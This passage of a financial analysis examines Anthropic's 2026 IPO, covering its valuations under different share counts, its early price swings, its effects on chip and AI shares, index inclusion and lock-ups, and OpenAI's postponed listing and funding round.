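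Other investors bought more than three times as many Anthropic shares at $83, which is better evidence that the price was fair. Anthropic also had enough cash before the IPO to pay the next year's computing bills without its suppliers' money.

The partners received Class N shares, which have no votes. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. These 313 million shares could therefore add to the float.

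### Why $2 trillion seemed to become $1.27 trillion in a day

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that the company's valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and had fallen to $1.27 trillion by the close, which suggests that Anthropic lost more than a third of its value in a few hours.

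Most of that apparent loss comes from mixing two share counts. The $1.49 trillion valuation at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, the fully diluted count. The $1.27 trillion valuation at $97.17 implies about 13 billion, the count of existing shares. *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives two valuations for the first close, $1.27 trillion and $1.76 trillion.

| Share price | Basic market value | Fully diluted valuation |
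|---|---|---|
| $83, offer price | $1.08 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.46 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.27 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $73.85, low in the second week | $0.97 trillion | $1.34 trillion |
| About $126, close on 4 December | $1.65 trillion | $2.28 trillion |

On either measure, the shares lost 13% between the first trade and the first close.

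Employee stock compensation explains more than half of the 5 billion share gap between the two counts. Employees held around 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron. The options cost only $2.91 a share on average to exercise, so nearly all of them should eventually become shares. Convertible securities held by Anthropic's investors may account for some of the rest.

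The choice of measure also affects comparisons with other companies. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, ranked Anthropic's IPO second by valuation, at $1.5 trillion against SpaceX's $1.77 trillion. But SpaceX's figure is a basic market value. Anthropic's basic market value at its offer price was $1.08 trillion, about 39% less than SpaceX's.

### Below the offer price and back

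Anthropic's shares fell to $85.12 on the morning of 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026). They closed that day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, 34% below the price of the first trade.

On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, the shares opened at $78 and recovered to $82.79, still just below the offer price (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic rises 6.1% after-hours as AI sector rallies*, 2026). They gained 11% on the next trading day and 16% on 30 November, when they closed at $106.45 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

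The shares passed $110 on 1 December and later reached $123.20. AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) gives the close on 3 December as $121.04.

On 4 December, the shares reached $124.17 soon after the market opened, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). They recovered to finish 4.1% higher, according to an AI-generated 新浪财经 article, *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026). That puts the close at about $126, or 52% above the offer price.

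At that price, the fully diluted valuation exceeded the $2 trillion that six backers had predicted in August. The shares reached that level within three weeks, which is a little surprising because prospective buyers had said in early November that $1.5 trillion was too high.

Pejic credits the recovery to Anthropic's entry into an MSCI index and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. The wider market was also recovering on the two days with the biggest gains.

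### What other shares did

Some analysts had expected a good debut to help the whole industry. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson said it would create "a huge sense of relief about investing in AI". Analysts at Yorkville Ives & Co called it a big near-term win for the technology sector that should restore some confidence. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, had warned that a poor performance could weaken sentiment towards AI shares.

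| Date | Anthropic's close | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17, up 17% from the offer price | Nasdaq down 2.25%, Dow Jones down 2.19% |
| 20 November | $88.30, down 9% | Nvidia down about 14%, AMD down about 13% |
| 25 November | $82.79, up | AI infrastructure shares down |
| 27 November | About $91.90, up 11% | Nasdaq Composite up 2.3%, SK Hynix up 7.5% |
| 30 November | $106.45, up 16% | Nasdaq Composite up 1.5%, chip shares up |
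| 3 December | $121.04, up 8% | Some cybersecurity shares up |
| 4 December | About $126, up 4% | Nvidia down more than 7%, Philadelphia chip index down 6.4% |

The relief did not come in the first two days. The Nasdaq fell on the day of the debut, and on 20 November the Nasdaq Composite lost all its gains for the year, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*. Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) reported that the index was down more than 3% during that day's trading and the S&P 500 nearly 2%.

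These falls extended a decline that had begun six weeks earlier. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Other shares might have fallen further if Anthropic's IPO had failed, but any such benefit was too small to distinguish from the effects of other news, including Nvidia's change of leadership and a reported investigation of its accounts.

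Investors seemed to treat the sale as information about demand for AI. *Stock market sell-off deepens as Anthropic slides* (Watkins, 2026) reported that shares along the AI supply chain had been moving on even minor news about the deal's size or price. Anthropic's first day gave investors a mixed signal. They had expected a jump because orders were close to seven times the offering. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, but they had fallen steadily from the price at which public trading began, so anyone who judged demand by the opening trade would have been disappointed.

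Amazon's share price gives a rough indication of how much owning part of Anthropic mattered. Before the market opened on 20 November, Anthropic was down 14%, the cloud company CoreWeave 6% and Amazon 2% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads*). Anthropic's fall took about $178 billion off its basic market value. A stake of 10% to 21% would have lost $18 billion to $37 billion, or 0.7% to 1.4% of Amazon's value of roughly $2.7 trillion, so the stake could explain between a third and two-thirds of Amazon's fall. CoreWeave fell three times as far as Amazon with no known stake in Anthropic, so worries about AI spending in general probably caused much of both companies' falls.

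### Selling to pay for the shares

Funds may also have sold other shares to pay for Anthropic's. They had to pay by 20 November, and chip shares fell sharply that day and recovered the following week. Price pressure should produce this pattern. It fits SpaceX's listing less well, because chip shares kept falling for weeks then.

There are two problems with this explanation. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reported that such shares were still losing ground on 25 November, three trading days after investors had paid. A fall caused by the need for cash should have been over by then. (24/7 Wall St. showed AMD up 6.1% and Nvidia up 3.6% that day, but it seems to have measured from the opening prices, so both could have risen during the session and still lost ground since the day before.)

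The amounts are also too small to explain the Nasdaq's 17.9% decline. Even at Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of 5, the sale would have lowered the value of US shares by less than 1%. Chip makers could have lost more if funds sold mainly chip shares.

### From late November to 4 December

Anthropic and other AI shares rose on 27 and 30 November. On 27 November the memory-chip maker SK Hynix gained 7.5%, and Broadcom and TSMC also rose (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). On 30 November the gains spread to makers of optical and storage equipment, while crypto-linked shares fell (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

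Those two days are the best evidence that Anthropic's success helped its suppliers, since a more valuable Anthropic can more easily raise the money to pay them. But a general recovery in demand for AI shares would produce the same pattern, and would also lift Anthropic more than the index, because a newly listed company with a small float tends to have a volatile share price.

The link weakened in December. On the morning of 2 December, Anthropic was up 5.7% from its opening price and AMD 2.5%, while Nvidia was down 1.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). Asana, a software company that works with Anthropic, was down 4.5%, although it had gained 4.6% on 25 November, when Anthropic also rose. Asana's moves show no steady relationship with Anthropic's, but one company is too few to judge software shares by.

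Some cybersecurity shares rose on 3 December as technology companies pushed for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). US agencies said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. If Anthropic's models contributed to the rise in cybersecurity shares, the cause was the models' capabilities, as with Indian IT shares in February, and not the listing.

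On 4 December Anthropic rose while almost every other large AI company fell. Nvidia lost more than 7%, and AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Alphabet also dropped. 新浪财经 gives two reasons: Nvidia had delayed filing its quarterly report amid a review of its internal controls, and OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue had missed the company's own target.

The second reason could lower chip makers' shares and raise Anthropic's, because a weaker OpenAI may order fewer chips and may lose customers to Anthropic. 新浪财经 also suggests that investors were moving money from chip makers to AI developers with a clearer path to profit. That is plausible, but the article has no figures on who bought or sold.

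Alphabet fell even though Anthropic rose 4.1%, which shows how little Alphabet's stake in Anthropic mattered on an ordinary day. The rise added about $65 billion to Anthropic's basic market value, so a 15% stake would have gained about $10 billion, well under 1% of Alphabet's multitrillion-dollar market value.

### Relief or an ordinary first day?

Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, told Cameron that a 17% gain is about average for an American IPO. He thought the gain reflected the banks' financial engineering more than demand for AI. SpaceX's shares had gained 19% on their first day but were below their offer price five weeks later.

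He is right that the percentage is weak evidence, because it depends on the price the underwriters chose. If they had priced the shares at $90 and the first close had still been $97.17, the gain would have been only 8% with the same demand. By choosing $83, they gave IPO buyers a one-day paper gain of about $16 billion, at the expense of Anthropic and its co-founders.

The amount of money raised is better evidence for the optimists. Investors paid $93.5 billion for shares in a company with an operating loss in its latest quarter, while the Nasdaq 100 was 13% below its peak. The company would have found it very hard to raise that much if investors had lost faith in AI altogether. But the prices of 20 November suggest that they did not want more chip shares.

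David Trainer, chief executive of the research firm New Constructs, went further than Tsoukalas. He called the business "terribly unprofitable" and the IPO a chance for Wall Street to cash out. Existing holders supplied only 2% of the shares in the offering, so they did little cashing out then, but they may do more in the next few months, when many more of them will be free to sell.

Terrats (2026) notes in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that 11 of the 15 biggest US IPOs since 2006 were trading below their offer price after a year. He runs a company that builds its products on Claude, so he has no obvious reason to cite the figure other than its relevance. The sample is small, though, and some of the companies listed just before the whole market fell.

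### Index funds and a small float

The 980 million shares in the initial sale were about 7.5% of Anthropic's 13 billion existing shares. With the underwriters' extra shares, the float was about 8.5%. If an index weighted Anthropic by all its shares instead of its float, funds tracking the index would have to buy more shares than were available to trade.

Suppose the shares trade at $100, which makes the whole company worth $1.3 trillion and a 7.5% float worth $98 billion. Suppose also that the other companies in an index are worth $23 trillion, roughly the value of the Nasdaq-100 in July, and that funds with $800 billion in assets track it.

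| What the index counts | Anthropic's weight | Purchases by index funds | Share of the float |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 5.4% | $43 billion | 44% |
| Three times the float, as in the Nasdaq-100 | 1.3% | $10 billion | 10% |
| The float alone, as in MSCI's indexes | 0.4% | $3.4 billion | 3.5% |

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on 21 December. More than 200 products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Of that $6 billion in expected buying, the Invesco QQQ fund alone would account for about $4.5 billion. Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026) cites a lower Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $4.6 billion for total fund buying.

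Both estimates are well below the $10 billion in the example. Some products that follow the index may use derivatives instead of holding the shares, as some may have done with SpaceX.

At $121 a share, $6 billion would buy about 50 million shares, or 4.4% of the float. Investors traded $21.6 billion of Anthropic's shares on 4 December, so the index funds' purchases would be less than a third of one busy day's trading. If the funds raise the $6 billion by selling other holdings, the effect on the other Nasdaq-100 companies should be even smaller, because the funds would sell less than 1% of the $800 billion they manage.

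Under the fast-entry rule, Anthropic could have joined the Nasdaq-100 after its fifteenth trading day, 10 December. Nasdaq instead added it in the index's annual reshuffle, as MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains. Funds will therefore be trading many other shares on the same date, which will make Anthropic's effect on those shares even harder to detect.

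MSCI's global indexes have a shorter wait of ten trading days, which Anthropic completed on 3 December. Its shares had already risen past $110 by 1 December, and Pejic attributes the rise partly to the inclusion in MSCI's indexes. MSCI's rule was public, so traders could have bought early to sell to index funds later.

But the index funds' purchases were probably much too small to explain a rise that large. At the price on 30 November, Anthropic's float was worth about $120 billion, or 0.16% of all US shares. A $100 billion fund that copied the US market would have needed only $160 million of Anthropic shares. Even if all of the $5.79 trillion tied to MSCI's indexes had copied the US market, the funds would have bought about $9 billion, whereas Anthropic's basic market value had risen by about $310 billion since 25 November.

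### When more shares can trade

From the first day of trading, 19 November, current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares, subject to conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). That is equal to 28% of the shares the public had bought in the IPO.

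If many employees sold at once, they may have helped push the price down from $111.50. They had good reason to sell, since much of their wealth was in one company and they had waited years for a market. A fall caused by this extra supply of shares would be weak evidence about demand for AI.

Other holders may be able to sell 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, which would be 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February if counted from 18 November. The filing sets caps and conditions for each release, so the amounts are uncertain. MarketWatch warned that the supply could depress the share price over the next year.

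About 12 billion existing shares were outside the public offering, more than ten times the number offered. If holders sold 5% of them on 15 December, they would add 600 million shares to the market. Index funds are expected to buy about 50 million six days later.

Many holders will keep their shares, especially Anthropic's suppliers and the founders who run it. But Goldman Sachs found that a company's float typically grows to 46% of its shares within a year. If Anthropic's did the same, nearly 5 billion more shares would become tradable, worth around $600 billion at the 4 December price. Selby thought the ends of insiders' lock-ups could contribute to a broader market correction. Ofek and Richardson's findings suggest that Anthropic's own shares, at least, may fall on those dates.

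## OpenAI's postponed listing and the funding of private AI companies

OpenAI initially expected to list in 2026, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). By December it planned to list in the first half of 2027 and was having trouble completing a private funding round. Some investors blamed Anthropic's IPO, although the trouble had started weeks before it.

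### From the June filing to 2027

OpenAI described its June filing as an option to go public sooner if that turned out to be best. On 26 June Bloomberg reported that the company might wait until 2027. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Sam Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. According to Newcomer, Altman wanted to reach it in the private markets first.

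Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13% in a day on news of the postponement. This is better evidence of a listing effect than most of the year's share-price moves, because the news was about the listing rather than products or sales. A delay of a few months should barely change what OpenAI is worth, but SoftBank's investors may have worried about when it could turn its stake into cash, or taken the delay as a sign that buyers would not value OpenAI at $1 trillion.

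On 12 September, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. He cited work on safety, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and cooperation between the industry and governments, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that market conditions were not the reason.

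A few days later, newspapers reported that large investors had offered to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing its latest models and demand for its coding tool Codex. One person familiar with the talks said the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by another quarter or two.

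Investors were therefore offering more than June's $1 trillion, and OpenAI still chose to stay private. That gives Altman's explanation some support, though the company may just have wanted a higher price. It also had reason to wait because a prospectus would have had to disclose that its revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time.

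In September, OpenAI originally sought $30 billion in the round at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Faisal. By 24 October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to Ishtiaque's *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (2026), and it later sought no more than $20 billion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit the rest. One adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest.

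Even the reduced target is 47% above the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's last completed funding round, in March. Some reports give $730 billion instead because they exclude the $122 billion that investors committed in the round.

### Is OpenAI's loss 24 times Anthropic's?

OpenAI told investors on 10 November that its third-quarter revenue had reached $10 billion, its first quarter at that level and almost three times the figure for a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The other OpenAI figures in the table come from press reports, mostly of documents that The Wall Street Journal saw, while Anthropic's come from its prospectus.

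| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating result, including stock pay | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue, including stock pay | $2.35 | $1.03 |

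Pejic wrote that OpenAI's operating losses were 24 times Anthropic's, which is correct for losses of $13.5 billion and $567 million. Both figures include share-based pay. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of that pay, according to Parekh, so dividing it by Anthropic's $567 million would give a ratio of 19 but mix two measures. The companies' adjusted losses can't be compared because Anthropic made a profit on that basis, though its adjustment also excludes about $2 billion of charges for donations.

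The ratio is large mainly because Anthropic's loss was close to zero. If Anthropic had spent $500 million less, OpenAI's loss would have been about 200 times Anthropic's, with its own results unchanged. Costs are a steadier comparison. OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the quarter, a third more than Anthropic's roughly $17.5 billion, and took in 41% less revenue.

The two companies also count sales through partners differently, as Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would count $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost. For some partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share, which here would be $80. Either method leaves $80 to cover other costs, so the difference makes OpenAI's revenue look smaller relative to Anthropic's but does not explain its losses.

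OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. But its adjusted loss rose by $0.8 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue.

### Anthropic's price as a limit on OpenAI's

Until November, a fund that wanted shares in a leading AI developer had to buy into a private round, with limited information and no easy way to sell. It can now buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, read accounts filed with the regulator and sell on any trading day. Pejic asks why an investor would choose OpenAI instead, given its smaller revenue and much larger losses, unless it came at a heavy discount. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors were already frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed.

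Anthropic's share price also gives them a starting point for negotiating. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was $1.49 trillion, or 22 times its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. OpenAI's revenue on the same basis is $40 billion, so the same multiple would value it at about $880 billion. OpenAI is asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 31 times revenue.

The table repeats the calculation at other Anthropic share prices. The last column subtracts an illustrative 25%, which is not an estimate, to account for OpenAI's heavier losses.

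| Anthropic share price | Multiple of annualised revenue | OpenAI at the same multiple | OpenAI at a 25% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85, low in the second week | 20 | $790 billion | $590 billion |
| $83, offer price | 22 | $880 billion | $660 billion |
| $97.17, first close | 26 | $1.04 trillion | $780 billion |
| About $126, close on 4 December | 34 | $1.34 trillion | $1.01 trillion |

OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion at Anthropic's multiple only if Anthropic's shares trade at about $118 or more. They traded far below that for their first week and a half, which supports Pejic's argument, but closed above it on 3 and 4 December. The word "cap" is therefore misleading, because a listed rival's price can raise OpenAI's valuation as easily as lower it. In early December, OpenAI's target looked too high only if the company was valued at a discount of more than about 7% to Anthropic's multiple.

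OpenAI's losses make a discount of that size easy to defend, but the difference in how the two companies count revenue supports a higher value for OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue were 10% higher by Anthropic's method, its value at the offer-price multiple would be about $970 billion instead of $880 billion.

Pejic calls OpenAI's position a "down-round trap". A down round, in which a company sells shares at a lower price than in the previous round, gives earlier investors a paper loss and means the company has to sell more of itself to raise the same sum. Pejic adds that it would undermine OpenAI's story about its prospects. A listing at $1 trillion would count as a down round for some investors but not others. Those who bought in March at a valuation of $852 billion would have a gain, while those who supplied the recent $11 billion at $1.25 trillion would have lost a fifth.

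A lower valuation would have a fairly mild effect on fundraising. To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 4.8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 6.8% at $880 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike giving up another 2% of the company, but the loss would hardly stop OpenAI from paying for computing power. The problem is more serious if investors take a low price as a reason not to buy at all.

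### OpenAI's reasons for asking more

OpenAI has a far larger consumer business than Anthropic's. About 1.2 billion people use its products every week, and nearly 100 million of them pay. In August, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, less than a dollar per weekly user, so OpenAI has room to earn more from people who don't pay. But Pejic argues that ChatGPT's lead among consumers is shrinking and that Google can reach the same people through its search engine and phones.

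OpenAI can make a stronger case on growth than it could in the summer. Its quarterly growth rose from 18% to nearly 50%, while Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47%. Its enterprise business doubled during the third quarter and now provides most of its revenue, which weakens the criticism that it chose consumers over companies. Pejic cites an estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share, but the estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which owns a valuable stake in Anthropic. OpenAI's growth came partly from aggressive price cuts, however, and investors can't yet tell how much of it will last.

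OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would be only about 12 times the 2027 forecast, but that forecast is demanding. OpenAI's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $22.4 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. September's annualised revenue of about $50 billion was already equivalent to about $12.5 billion a quarter, so either the 2026 forecast is cautious or growth has nearly stopped. From $12.6 billion a quarter, revenue would have to grow by about 32% in every quarter of 2027 to reach $105 billion for the year.

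Private funding gives OpenAI more time before it needs to list. Its cash burn could reach $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Radar Digital cites. The $122 billion that investors committed in March would cover both years if they pay all of it. OpenAI may also borrow. The expected participants in the current round include SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. The adviser who reported no interest from clients also spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, so their participation is weaker evidence for the price than new investors' participation would be.

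The Financial Times thought it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

### Trouble before and after the IPO

One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". The remark is more credible because the investor owns OpenAI shares, but OpenAI's difficulties began before the listing, which limits how much the listing can explain. OpenAI cut its valuation almost four weeks before Anthropic listed. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (2026) reported on 2 November that the round was falling short, before Anthropic had set a price range.

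OpenAI's lower revenue figure is enough to explain the cut in its valuation. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, after telling investors a month earlier that it was $70 billion. If investors had kept to the same multiple of revenue, the valuation would have fallen from $1.4 trillion to $1 trillion, but OpenAI lowered it by only 11%.

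Expectations of the IPO may still have contributed. Investors had already seen leaked figures from Anthropic's draft prospectus, so they could compare the two companies.

The IPO may have made the last $9 billion harder to find. The reported total was about $11 billion both on 6 November and at the start of December. But AI shares fell heavily for part of that time, and Landymore notes that worries about spending and regulation were hurting the whole industry. Anthropic's recovery partly tests whether its share price is holding OpenAI back, because if so, the round should become easier to fill while Anthropic trades above $118.

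### Venture capital

Venture firms pool money from pension funds, endowments and other backers to buy stakes in private companies. Only a few made large gains on Anthropic. Terrats names Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound Ventures and Menlo Ventures, whose stakes are worth more than ten times what they invested. If a $500 million fund had put $30 million into Anthropic and made ten times its money, that stake would be worth 60% of the fund's original size. Backers of firms that missed out are asking where their AI returns are.

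Among US funds that finished raising money in the first nine months of 2026, the 6% with $500 million or more took 78% of the capital. The average large fund raised about 55 times as much as the average smaller one. Anthropic's IPO cannot have directly caused this concentration, because the figures stop in September. The figures also don't show that concentration was increasing, since large funds raise more by definition.

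Terrats attributes the pattern to the cost of computing power, which only funds with at least $1 billion can help cover. Past success probably matters too. Dotan and colleagues cite data showing that the venture firms with the most capital have typically backed the most unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion). A firm with more capital can make more investments, and the successful ones help it attract further capital.

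The money from listings was just as concentrated. Venture-backed companies had raised $92 billion in US IPOs by mid-July, and SpaceX raised $75 billion of that, or 82%. Smaller companies could still list, with 28 venture-backed IPOs in the first half of the year.

Terrats warns of a possible "extinction event" for many venture firms and advises the smaller ones to cut costs by automating their back offices. His company sells software and services to such firms, so he has a financial interest in that advice. These firms could still invest in start-ups that build legal, coding and accounting tools on other companies' models. Terrats says the number of such tools is growing, and the start-ups that make them do not need to build data centers.

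Anthropic's IPO will affect venture funding later, because most of the gains are still unrealized. As lock-ups end, venture firms can sell their Anthropic shares or distribute them to their backers, who may put some of the proceeds into new funds. The firms that held Anthropic shares will find it easiest to raise that money, which could make venture capital more concentrated in 2027.
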